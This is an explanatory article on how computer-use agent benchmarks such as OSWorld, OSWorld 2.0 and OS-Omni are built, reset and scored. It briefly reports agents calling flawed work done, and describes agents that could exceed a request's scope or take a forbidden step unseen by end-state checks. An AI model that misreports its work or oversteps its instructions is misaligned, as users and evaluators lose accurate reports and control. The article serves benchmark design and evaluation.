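# Evaluation environments for computer-use agents: reproducible starts, task reset and success checks

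## What a computer-use test consists of

A computer-use agent consists of a language model and surrounding software that together operate a computer through its graphical interface. It receives images of the screen and responds with clicks, drags and keystrokes. In principle, it can use any program a person can, without a special connection to that program. In a test, a researcher gives the agent a task in plain language, such as deleting the cookies Amazon has saved. The agent works on a virtual computer, and a program then inspects the computer's resulting state. A set of such tasks with a common scoring procedure is a benchmark, and developers often quote benchmark scores when they release a new model.

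### One episode, from start to score

Most later benchmarks build on OSWorld. To show how the benchmark works, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a bookkeeping spreadsheet updated from a folder of receipts.

Before the agent does anything, a controlling program called the harness reads the task's configuration file. It starts a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software on another computer. The machine starts from a snapshot, a saved state it can always return to. The harness then downloads the spreadsheet and the receipt images to the desktop and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc. The virtual machine, its applications and any services connected to it make up the environment.

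The harness then sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model returns an action as a short piece of Python code, such as a click at pixel (300, 540), and the harness runs it inside the virtual machine and sends back a new screenshot. The agent might open a receipt, find the amount, go back to the spreadsheet and type the amount into the next empty row, taking several steps per receipt. The loop ends when the model outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to signal that the task is impossible, or reaches its step limit (15 in the original experiments). One attempt, from the prepared start to the stop, is called an episode, and the record of its observations and actions is called a trajectory.

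Scoring begins only then. The harness brings the spreadsheet's window to the front, saves the file if necessary, copies it out of the virtual machine and compares chosen cells with a reference copy that the task's author prepared. The program that makes this comparison is the success check. It returns a score from 0 to 1 and differs from task to task. For the request about Amazon's cookies, it reads the browser's stored cookies. For a request to address an e-mail to everyone who has not paid tuition, it looks for the right addresses in the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the windows and controls on screen.

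The score does not depend on the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), models did 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They lost few points, mostly by misreading values on the screen, but they usually still reported the flawed work as done.

### Why recorded demonstrations were not enough

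Live test environments take a lot of work to build and run, so researchers first tried a simpler method. They recorded every screen and action as people performed tasks. They could then show a model a recorded screen, have it predict the next action and compare its answer with the person's. Mind2Web collected 2,350 such tasks from websites, and Android in the Wild collected about 30,000 from phones. This method doesn't require a live computer, and the recordings never change.

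A recording holds one route to the goal, but most jobs on a computer have several. If the demonstrator copied a cell through the Edit menu, a model that presses Ctrl+C gets the same result faster, but the comparison marks it wrong. Xie and colleagues' main complaint against the older datasets is that this kind of scoring assumes a single solution and penalises correct alternatives. Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) likewise object in *Windows Agent Arena* that no static dataset can capture the range of routes an agent might take.

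A recording also contains only the screens that followed the demonstrator's own actions. If the model opens the wrong menu, there is no next screen to show it, so the test cannot measure whether the model would have corrected the mistake by closing the menu. A live machine produces a next screen whatever the agent does, and a check on the final state does not depend on which steps the agent took. However, someone has to write a program for every task that checks whether the result is acceptable.

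### OSWorld and the benchmarks that followed

Live test environments before OSWorld mostly confined the agent to web pages or one kind of program. MiniWoB++, for example, used small synthetic pages, and WebArena used a few kinds of website. OSWorld, which came out in April 2024 from the University of Hong Kong and partner institutions, gave the agent an ordinary Ubuntu Linux desktop with a browser, an office suite, an e-mail program, a media player and a code editor. Its 369 tasks come from things real users wanted done. Many begin partway through a piece of work, with files already open, because people tend to ask for help at that point. Nine of the paper's authors wrote the starting configurations and the checks, which use 134 different evaluation functions.

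The design spread quickly to other systems. For Windows, Bonatti and colleagues built 154 tasks, about two thirds of them adapted from OSWorld's, and ran them in parallel in Microsoft's cloud, which cut a full evaluation from a day or more to as little as 20 minutes. Their best agent completed 19.5% of the tasks, and an unassisted person completed 74.5%. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also started from OSWorld's infrastructure, but it has 181 new tasks based on 16 occupations, and 78% of them need more than one application. macOSWorld (2025) and *MacAgentBench* (2026) test agents on Apple's desktop, and *MacAgentBench* lets the agent mix clicks with typed shell commands. AndroidWorld and *iOSWorld* (2026) test agents on phones.

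MMBench-GUI (2025) covers Windows, Linux, macOS, the web, Android and iOS, though the tasks in its first two levels are offline. OS-Omni (November 2026) runs live tasks on the same six platforms and adds tasks that span a desktop and a phone.

### Where scores stand

When OSWorld appeared, the best agent completed 12.24% of the benchmark's tasks and people completed 72.36%. On tasks that involved several applications, the highest agent score was 6.57%. The models of the time had trouble working out exact click coordinates from screenshots, repeated actions that had already failed, and lost track of the task when an unexpected window popped up.

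In July 2025 the maintainers, who had collected about 300 reported problems, issued a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. Scores on it have risen quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9% in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% that October, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% in March 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August. The earliest of these runs allowed 50 steps and the rest 100. Claude Opus 4.8 came between the last two, with the 83.5% that *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) cites. The best agents now score well above the human figure of 72.36%, but that figure comes from the original tasks, before the repairs, so the comparison is not exact.

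Short desktop tasks thus no longer distinguish the strongest models. Artificial Analysis abandoned a planned benchmark of office work in the browser when GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Harder tests have replaced them. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, half of which take a person more than about 1.6 hours, and in June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. The newest figures are for an update, OSWorld 2.1. On its offline set, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These are partial scores, which give credit for the share of a task's conditions that the agent met, so the 89.3% is not comparable with the 20.6% or with the 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified.

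Nearly all this progress has been on Linux, and agents do much worse on other platforms. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, with 48 for each of six platforms and another 12 workflows in which a desktop and an Android phone share one screen. People needed an average of 67.5 steps per task, compared with 15 for OSWorld. The human volunteers had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before, so their results reflect ordinary competence, and an expert could do better. Success rates, in per cent, for people and the three strongest models were as follows.

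| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| Web | 76.9 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 81.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Desktop with phone | 83.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| Mean of the rows above | 77.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 58.6 |

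All three models beat people on Linux but trail them on Windows, macOS and iOS. The best iOS result is 33.5 points below the human one, a gap of sixteen tasks out of 48. Differences between the platforms' tasks seem unlikely to explain this, because the annotators matched difficulty by counting the steps a person would need, and the human success rates on the six single platforms are within about seven points of each other. More training on Linux may account for part of the models' lead there. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a toolkit for training and testing these agents, includes 2,429 training tasks in a Linux sandbox modelled on OSWorld but lists no training environments for Macs or iPhones.

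Opus 5.5 has the highest mean in the last row, but its lead depends on how the tasks are weighted. The mean gives the 12 desktop-and-phone workflows the same weight as the 48 tasks on any other platform. If every task counts equally, GPT-6 Astra ranks first, with 201 of the 300 tasks solved, and Opus 5.5 second, with 200.

### Why the environment matters

A model's score on a benchmark, such as 63% on OSWorld, depends on the agent, the machine it worked on, the state the machine started in, the rule that ended the episode and the check that scored the result. Changing any of these can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two generations of models.

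The stopping rule alone can change a model's score. On the leaderboard that Yutori reproduces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since entries with repeated runs on the same leaderboard have standard deviations of at most 2.2 points. The software around the model also affects the score. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 67.1% in one company's agent and 76.3% in a university group's agent that lets the model write code as well as click.

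Eight OSWorld tasks depend on Google Drive, and their starting state may not be set up properly when the network address changes. *OSWorld* therefore accepts results on the other 361 tasks as well as on all 369, so two valid scores may cover different sets of tasks.

The effect of the success check on scores is harder to isolate, but *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) provides some evidence. It broke more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether an agent had met each one, comparing their judgments with those of human annotators. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method and 83.4% on OSWorld's usual checks of the end result. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, but the two methods also require different things of an agent.

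Even with every setting held fixed, a test may measure a different skill from the one its name suggests. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks can be done entirely by typing commands in a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and scripts. It also found that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors that made them invalid. An agent that gains five points on OSWorld may have become better at using a screen, or it may have learned to use commands instead more often. Telling these apart requires the trajectories and the details of the set-up as well as the score.

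## Specify the task as a partially observable decision problem

Papers on computer-use agents usually describe a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps and cannot see everything that affects the outcome. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), for example, takes the model from a 1998 article by Kaelbling and colleagues. A test builder can use the model as a list of decisions to make. Several common faults in desktop tests occur where a real computer does not fit the model.

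### The parts of the model on a real desktop

Xie and colleagues write an OSWorld task as (S, O, A, T, R).

S is the set of states the computer can be in. Each state includes the contents of every file, the memory of every running program, the settings, the open windows and the clock. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, also includes the state of the network and databases. Nobody could write out a full state, but a virtual machine snapshot is close to a stored copy of one.

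O is the set of observations the harness can pass to the agent. In OSWorld, an observation contains the instruction plus a screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both. The screenshot is 1920 by 1080 pixels by default and includes the mouse pointer. Shen and colleagues used screenshots alone for their OS-Omni results because every platform can supply them, while accessibility data is sometimes incomplete or missing.

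A is the set of actions. An OSWorld agent may return any valid Python code that uses pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. It may also return DONE, FAIL or WAIT. The code can contain a loop, so a single action, which counts as one step, may make one click or fifty. Xie and colleagues also provide a stricter set of 13 action types, such as click, drag and scroll, for researchers who want to train agents by reinforcement learning.

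T is the transition function, which OSWorld writes as T: S × A → S. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state. On a desktop, the operating system, the applications and the network compute this function by running, and nobody writes it down.

The reward function R maps a state and an action to a number. The general definition allows any real number, but OSWorld's implementation is R: S × A → [0, 1]. It returns 0 until the final step, then 1 for success, a fraction for partial success, or 0 for failure.

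OSWorld's list leaves out the standard model's rule connecting states to observations. *HybridCUA* (2026), which describes an agent that mixes clicks with typed commands, writes this rule as o_t ~ O(· | s_t), meaning that the state at step t determines the probability of each observation the agent might receive. In *HybridCUA*, an observation is a screenshot plus any text that the last command printed. *Lost in Recovery* instead splits each state into a component that the agent observes and one that stays hidden.

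The agent can't observe the state directly, so it must choose its next action from the history of observations and actions, (o_0, a_0, …, o_t). In theory it could condense this history into a belief, a probability distribution over the machine's possible states. A language model works from only the part of the history that the harness puts in its prompt. OSWorld's original agents received only the three most recent observations and actions, so they could lose track of anything they had seen or done earlier.

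### Deleting Amazon's cookies

Deleting Amazon's cookies takes a few clicks in one application, but most of the relevant state is not visible on the screen. A cookie is a small record that a website stores in the browser, for instance to keep a user signed in. Chrome keeps its cookies in a database file, which is part of the state.

Suppose two virtual machines both show Chrome with an empty tab, but only one has Amazon cookies stored. Their screenshots are identical, so the agent receives the same observation from two different states. If it answers DONE at once, the success check returns 0 on the machine with cookies and 1 on the machine without. The reward depends on a fact that isn't in the screenshot, so better vision would not help. The agent has to take an action that reveals the fact, such as opening the settings page that lists stored site data.

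The agent also has to work out what the user means. Xie and colleagues print one request in two wordings. One asks for the removal of Amazon's cookies by name, and the other, in their appendix, asks for the removal of "all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved" without mentioning cookies. For the second version, they list the ability to understand an unprofessional expression. The agent must then know the way through Chrome's menus or look it up. Google's *Delete, allow and manage cookies in Chrome* starts from the More button and continues through Settings to Privacy and security.

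The scope of the request is harder to settle. Chrome can delete every site's cookies at once, but Google warns that deleting cookies may sign the user out of sites and erase saved preferences. The user named only Amazon, but the "tracking things" version ends with a wish that "those sites don't remember me", and an agent could read the plural as permission to delete more. The check doesn't resolve this, because in the simplified form that Xie and colleagues print, its rule covers only the domain .amazon.com. An agent that deleted every site's cookies would pass, even if that signed the user out everywhere. An agent that deleted only the .amazon.com cookies would also pass, even if Amazon had set others under another domain name.

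An agent can undo its own work by trying to verify it. After deleting the cookies, it might visit Amazon to confirm that the site no longer recognises the user. The visit would probably store new cookies, and the final check would then return 0. It would be safer for the agent to confirm the deletion on the settings page.

### What the reward can depend on

OSWorld scores a run from its last state and last action. In OS-Omni, Shen and colleagues use only the last state, defining the reward as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the trajectory, s_T is its final state and g is the task's success check. Two runs that end in the same state therefore always get the same score.

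*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) defines both the reward and the transitions more broadly. The reward can be written R(τ, I), where τ contains every state and action in the episode and I is the instruction. The transition function is T: S × A → Δ(S), where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

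Three situations bring out the differences.

| Situation | OSWorld: S × A → S, reward on last state and action | OS-Omni: g(s_T) | Reliability study: S × A → Δ(S), reward on whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does something forbidden on the way to a correct result | Counts only if it leaves a trace | Counts only if it leaves a trace | Can count |
| The agent correctly declares a task impossible | Can count | Counts only if the environment stores the declaration | Can count |
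| A page loads at a varying speed | No place for it | Left open | Part of the transitions |

Suppose the user adds, "but don't look at my saved passwords". The agent opens the password page, goes back and deletes the right cookies. The final cookie database is correct, so a check on it passes the run under either OSWorld's definition or OS-Omni's. OSWorld's general formula allows a reward on each state and action, so it could subtract a point when the password page opens, but the version that Xie and colleagues implemented gives no reward or penalty before the last step. They acknowledge that their checks do little to catch unnecessary damaging actions, and that they found no efficient way to detect side effects.

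A reward on the whole trajectory can return 0 for any run that includes the forbidden step, but only if someone writes a check for that step and the harness keeps the evidence the check needs. The harness normally saves screenshots and actions, not a copy of the whole machine after every step. The formula from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allows such a reward, but they ran their experiments on OSWorld's tasks, where the usual checks score the end of the run.

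A designer who prefers to score only the final state can also include a record of the agent's actions in that state. For example, if a service logs every page the agent opens, g(s_T) can use the log, provided the agent cannot edit it. *OSWorld 2.0* instead scores the final state and audits safety-sensitive conduct in separate reports.

Thirty of OSWorld's tasks are impossible because they ask for features that an application has dropped or never had. To credit an agent for answering FAIL on these tasks, the reward must depend on the last action as well as the state. According to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, an impossible task earns 1 if the last action was FAIL and 0 otherwise, while an ordinary task earns 0 if the last action was FAIL. A reward of g(s_T), which depends only on the final state, would give the same score to an agent that does nothing and reports success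 as to one that does nothing and correctly reports that the task is impossible. OS-Omni's agents can also end a run with a fail action, but the harness would have to record that action in the state passed to g for it to affect the score.

The two definitions also give different scores to an agent that deletes the cookies, misreads the settings page and stops with FAIL. OSWorld gives it 0, while a check on the final state alone gives it full marks. A user who cares only about the cookies would prefer the final-state check, but one who has to rely on the agent's report might not.

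The slow page concerns the transition function, T. An agent clicks a link and receives a screenshot two seconds later. In one run the page has loaded, and in another it is still blank. If T returns a single next state, the two runs must have started in different states. They did differ, in the load on a distant server or the traffic on the network, but the tester can neither see nor set either, so for practical purposes the outcome is random. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) calls the virtual machine "mostly-deterministic".

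Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found evidence that the randomness is real when they removed random sampling from three open models and ran each task three times. If the agent and machine were fully deterministic, the three runs of a task would all succeed or all fail, and the average success rate would equal the share of tasks solved every time. For OpenCUA, the average success rate was 25.9%, but only 18.0% of tasks were solved every time, so something other than the sampling must have varied between runs.

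The same transition function can be used with different rewards. For example, *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) combines deterministic transitions with a score for the whole trajectory.

### Step time and clock time

Random transitions can account for a slow page, but neither version of T represents the time the model takes to choose an action. In a POMDP, the agent's action applies to the same state it observed, whereas on a running computer the screen can change before the action arrives. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured the time from when the harness captured the screenshot to when it sent the mouse or keyboard input. The average on ten OSWorld tasks was 6.51 seconds, long enough for a dialog to open over the button the agent is about to click.

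Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, replace the state at step k with a screen s(t) that changes continuously. The agent observes the screen at time t_k and acts later. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen when the action arrives. An observation is premature if the harness takes the next screenshot before the computer has finished responding to an action, and the agent may then conclude that its click did nothing. Waiting for the screen to stop changing does not fully solve this, because a page can pause halfway through loading and a clock on the screen never stops.

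Most harnesses wait for a fixed time. OSWorld's documentation calls this pause a critical parameter and warns that agents perform poorly when it is too short. Even so, Su and colleagues found pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. Two laboratories running the same task can therefore give the same model different views of the same page.

How much this affects scores depends on the tasks. For *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) built five small tasks in which timing matters, such as clicking a notification before it disappears or typing a login code before it expires. They ran them under three conditions. In Paused, the task waits while the agent thinks, as a POMDP assumes. In Replay, the screen keeps changing, but a correct response stays valid until the agent acts. In Live, the task continues while the agent thinks. One agent succeeded in 96% of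 runs in Replay and 29% in Live, although it received the same observations on the same schedule in both.

A faster model is only one possible remedy. In a task with a moving balloon, Chen and Wang left the response time unchanged but used the latest screen to correct the click position just before sending the click. Success rose from 0% to 100% at the higher balloon speeds.

These tasks are designed to expose timing failures, which are less common in ordinary office work. Su and colleagues tested a small model that watches the screen continuously. It cancels the agent's reasoning or pending action when the screen has changed too much, and it ends the wait as soon as the page is ready. On 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, it cut the time spent outside reasoning by a third, and success was 68.0% with it and 66.3% without. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%,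 or by about two tasks. Poor timing on standard desktop tasks therefore seems mainly to slow agents down.

A designer can restore the POMDP's assumption that the state stays fixed while the agent chooses an action by pausing the virtual machine during the model's computation. The test then compares decisions fairly but hides failures that a user would encounter. If the machine keeps running, those failures appear, but the score also depends on the speed of the model's servers that day. Observation also takes time. OSWorld's documentation puts the average wait for an accessibility tree at about ten seconds, so an agent that requests this extra information acts on an older screen.

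### Remote services and other people

A virtual machine snapshot does not save or restore data on remote servers. If a task uses a Google Drive account, the files in that account are part of the decision problem's state because they affect what the agent sees and how it scores. A harness can therefore restore the machine perfectly and still start a run with a document that an earlier run left in the account.

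The reward can also depend on the outside world. Some OSWorld tasks involve facts that change, such as a paper's citation count. The check looks up the current value when it scores the run, so the correct answer can change from one day to the next. Newer benchmarks control much of this outside state themselves. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 web services, including e-mail, banking and team chat. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 applications for OS-Omni, and 180 of its 300 tasks use them.

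Other people also change the environment, and because a POMDP has only one agent, their actions have to be part of the transition function. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent is filing an expense claim when a new e-mail arrives that changes what the claim should contain. *OSWorld 2.0* distinguishes this from a moving screen, because the e-mail changes the task itself. An agent that never checks the inbox again will file the wrong claim without seeing anything odd.

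The designer must decide what triggers such a message. If it arrives after ten minutes, a fast agent may have finished while a slow one is still reading receipts, so the two face different problems. A trigger tied to an event, such as opening the claim form, gives both agents the same problem, although real colleagues do not time their e-mails to the recipient's progress.

The user can be part of the environment too. The expense claim contains an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. *OSWorld 2.0* has a simulated user who answers from a fixed set of facts. Those facts are hidden state, and asking a question is an action that reveals some of it.

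### What makes two runs the same task

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define a task as a pair, x = (s_0, I), where s_0 is the starting state and I is the instruction. OSWorld's 369 tasks have only 302 distinct starting states, so some tasks share a starting state but have different instructions. Two runs are attempts at the same task only if both the starting state and the instruction match.

A matching screenshot does not establish that the starting state is correct. In a task to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the browser window can look right even if the setup failed to put those cookies in the database, and an agent that does nothing will then pass. The tester therefore has to inspect the hidden state before the run, especially the part that the success check will read afterwards.

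Starting states need to match only in ways that could change an observation, a later transition or the reward. A perfect match is impossible because process numbers and memory addresses vary every time a computer starts, but these rarely matter. The system date must match if the instruction mentions "the past few days", as OSWorld's bookkeeping task does. Appearance may also need to match. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, even though one of the three runs behind the lower figure used the unchanged version. Kimi 2.5's rate barely changed.

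The instruction has to match word for word. A request about "cookies" and a request about "tracking things" may have the same starting state and check, but only the second tests whether the agent can work out what the user means. Wording can also greatly affect results. When the same researchers rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state the success criteria explicitly, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%.

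The pair (s_0, I) identifies a task only within a fixed environment, so the rest of the model has to match too:

- **Transitions:** the versions of the operating system and applications, and the behaviour of any remote service. A browser update that moves the cookie settings changes what a click does.
- **Observations:** the screen resolution, whether the agent receives the accessibility tree, and how long the harness waits before each screenshot.
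- **Actions:** whether the agent may run code or only click and type, and how much it may do in one step.
- **Reward:** the version of the success check, including any reference file or live value it uses.

When transitions are random, the same agent can take a different path on each run and succeed only sometimes, even in a reproducible set-up. The set-up fixes the agent's probability of success, so a second laboratory should expect a similar success rate over many runs, though results on individual tasks may differ.

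## Build the virtual desktop and connect the agent to it

Desktop benchmarks use virtual machines. The physical computer, called the host, runs a simulated one, called the guest, and the agent works only in the guest. If the agent worked directly on an ordinary laptop, one mistaken command might delete the owner's files, and someone would have to put everything back before the next task.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, the core of an operating system, so a Linux server can host a complete Windows guest with ordinary Windows applications. A container, a lighter way to isolate software, shares the host's kernel and cannot do this alone. The virtual machine also protects the host from damage, and the harness can return the guest to a snapshot after each run. Network access needs its own controls, because an agent with internet access can still affect other people, for example by sending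 a real e-mail from inside the guest.

### From the configuration file to the score

In OSWorld, most of the harness runs on the host and communicates with a small control server inside the guest. For the bookkeeping task described earlier, Xie and colleagues show how the parts work together:

1. **Configuration file.** Each task has a file that names the snapshot and contains the instruction, the setup steps and the details of the success check. The check's entry names the file to collect, the reference copy, the comparison function and the cells to compare.
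2. **Coordinator.** This program reads the file and starts the virtual machine from the snapshot.
3. **Task manager.** It turns each setup step into commands. Some commands go to the virtualisation software, which can start or restore the whole machine. Others go to the control server, which can open a file or resize a window. The task manager downloads the spreadsheet and receipts to the host first and then copies them into the guest.
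4. **Simulator.** During the episode, this program runs the code for each of the agent's actions in the guest.
5. **File retrieval and scoring.** After the last action, the task manager makes sure the spreadsheet is saved. A function called a getter copies it to the host, where the comparison function produces the score.

Scoring on the host means that the reference copy never has to enter the guest, where the agent might find it.

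A spreadsheet is easy to collect because it is a single file, but other applications keep the relevant information where an outside program cannot easily read it. Xie and colleagues had to prepare for this when they built the machine, so they opened a debugging port in Chrome to let a program on the host query the browser, and wrote a VS Code extension that reports the code editor's internal settings. For the e-mail program Thunderbird, they used a separate tool to decrypt stored account details. A builder therefore needs to know what the checks will read before finalising the machine's image, the disk file that holds its operating system and applications.

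### Local machines, containers and the cloud

Running a benchmark one task at a time is slow. Bonatti and colleagues estimate that each task takes 10 to 20 steps, at 10 to 30 seconds per step, so the 154 tasks in Windows Agent Arena would take between 4 and 26 hours. A physics simulator can run faster than real time, but an operating system runs many processes independently, and speeding up its clock is impractical. Running many machines at once saves time instead.

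XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes three approaches that OSWorld's maintainers have tried. They began with VMware, a commercial virtualisation program that researchers installed on their own computers. It suits one person developing a task, who can watch the guest's screen and intervene. But each guest takes a large share of a personal computer's memory and processor time, and full evaluations took too long. VMware also became harder to download after Broadcom bought the company.

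In the summer of 2024 the team added a second option, which uses the open-source program QEMU to run the virtual machine inside a Docker container. The virtual machine still has its own kernel, and the container packages QEMU and its settings so that other laboratories can easily start the same set-up. One server could then run 8 or even 16 environments, though the processors and memory they shared limited the number.

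The team then moved to Amazon's cloud, AWS, where it can run up to 50 environments at once. An evaluation that had taken more than ten hours now takes minutes. Anyone can still use VMware or Docker with the repaired tasks, but the maintainers run an agent themselves before they list its result as verified. This removes hosting differences from the comparison, but every verified result depends on the maintainers having time to run the agent.

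XLANG Lab credits Windows Agent Arena, which runs on Microsoft's Azure, with the idea of using the cloud. Each Azure machine runs a Docker container that holds a Windows 11 virtual machine, the agent and the scoring scripts. A control server inside Windows receives commands and returns observations and files. Azure's storage service supplies the Windows snapshot and keeps the logs. The harness divides the tasks evenly among the machines and combines the results. The ports that control Windows are not open to the internet, so outsiders cannot send commands to the virtual machine.

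The rented machine is itself virtual, so it has to support nested virtualisation, which lets it run another virtual machine inside itself. Bonatti and colleagues mainly used a type with 8 processor cores and 32 GB of memory, which cost $0.384 an hour in August 2024. At that price, 50 machines cost about $6.40 for 20 minutes, not counting the calls to the model. Running the tasks in series on one machine would save little money, because it would take about the same total machine time.

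### Windows and Apple devices

Licences and hardware make other operating systems harder to host than Linux. Bonatti and colleagues cannot distribute a ready-made Windows 11 image, so users must download a trial copy from Microsoft and run scripts to prepare it. Two laboratories may therefore get different Windows builds unless they record and match the version.

Apple's restrictions are tighter. Xie and colleagues built no macOS tasks because they understood that installing macOS on other companies' hardware would be illegal. Shen and colleagues include macOS and iOS tasks in OS-Omni, but running them requires Apple hardware. The macOS tasks run in virtual machines on Macs, and the iOS tasks run in Apple's phone simulator. A laboratory with only ordinary Linux servers therefore cannot reproduce the full OS-Omni result. It can run the Linux, web and Android tasks, and the Windows tasks if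 it has an activated copy of Windows.

OS-Omni hides these differences from the agent as far as it can. The agent issues the same kind of click on every platform, and a platform-specific program converts it into, for example, a pyautogui mouse event on Linux or a tap sent through Android's debugging tool.

### What the agent sees

The builder next has to choose what the agent observes. A screenshot is closest to what a person sees, but the model must work out from the pixels where to click. The accessibility tree gives each control's position as text, so even a model that cannot process images can use it. Set-of-Marks draws a numbered box around each control on the screenshot, and the model answers with a number instead of coordinates.

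In 2024 the choice made a large difference. Xie and colleagues measured these success rates, in per cent, on OSWorld's original tasks:

| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both | Set-of-Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.36 | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| GPT-4V | – | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |

For three of the four models, adding the tree to the screenshot roughly doubled the score, probably because the tree supplied coordinates the models could not find on their own. When Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures by GPT-4V agents, more than three quarters involved inaccurate clicks. Numbered boxes helped only some models, perhaps because a spreadsheet has so many cells that the boxes clutter the screen.

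The tree also has drawbacks. OSWorld's raw trees can run to millions of tokens, the units of text a model processes, so the harness has to filter them. Even then, about one tree in ten exceeds 6,300 tokens. Bonatti and colleagues found that querying the tree on Windows could take from a few seconds to several minutes. With one GPT-4o agent, adding the tree raised success from 9.3% to 13.3% but lengthened the median evaluation from 6.5 to 14.5 minutes. The tree's quality also depends on how carefully developers labelled each application's controls.

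Current models need this help much less. GPT-6 Astra beat people on OS-Omni's Linux tasks with screenshots alone, and *OSWorld 2.0* gives every model only screenshots. Screenshots are now the sensible default for a new benchmark. The tree remains useful for models that cannot process images and for checking whether an agent failed because it misread the screen.

An observation can also contain information that is not on the screen. The agent in Windows Agent Arena receives the titles of all open windows and the contents of the clipboard. It does not have to search for a hidden window, so its score is not directly comparable with that of an agent that sees only the screen.

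### What the agent may do

Most harnesses accept actions as pyautogui code, which Xie and colleagues preferred partly because it takes few tokens to explain in the prompt. Some model developers also provide a native computer tool, a fixed format in which their own models output clicks and keystrokes. *OSWorld 2.0* uses Anthropic's native tool for Claude models and pyautogui for the others.

A common format keeps the interface the same for every model, but a model used to another format may make avoidable errors. Each model probably performs closer to its best with its native tools, but the comparison then covers the tools as well as the models. A builder can measure the effect by running one model with both formats on a sample of tasks.

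The action set can also make a task easier. Windows Agent Arena has commands that open a named program or switch to a named window, so an agent never has to find an icon on the taskbar. A test of computer use might be expected to measure that skill.

The number of actions per step matters too. If the agent sends one action at a time, it sees the result of each before choosing the next. If it sends several together, or batches them, it saves time but cannot react when the first one goes wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* tested two Claude models both ways, with a limit of 500 steps:

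| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |

Batching cut the number of steps by nearly half while increasing the number of actions. The gains in completed tasks are less certain, at about two tasks out of 108 for Opus 4.8 and between four and five for Opus 4.7, whose partial score did not improve. Even so, a 500-step limit allows far more work when each step can hold several actions. GPT-5.5 always batches its actions in this benchmark, so the fair comparison is with the batched Claude results.

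### Typing commands instead of clicking

A desktop normally includes a terminal, a window for typed commands. By Epoch AI's count, about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal. In one of these, the agent must force a frozen program to quit from the command line, so it is meant to use the terminal. In another, it must install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes either one command or several clicks.

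Scripts can replace much of the clicking in a further 30% of tasks. One of these tasks asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet the user means, but a few lines of Python can then do the rest. These percentages depend on the judgement of one researcher, who classified every task, and a second, who checked a random sample.

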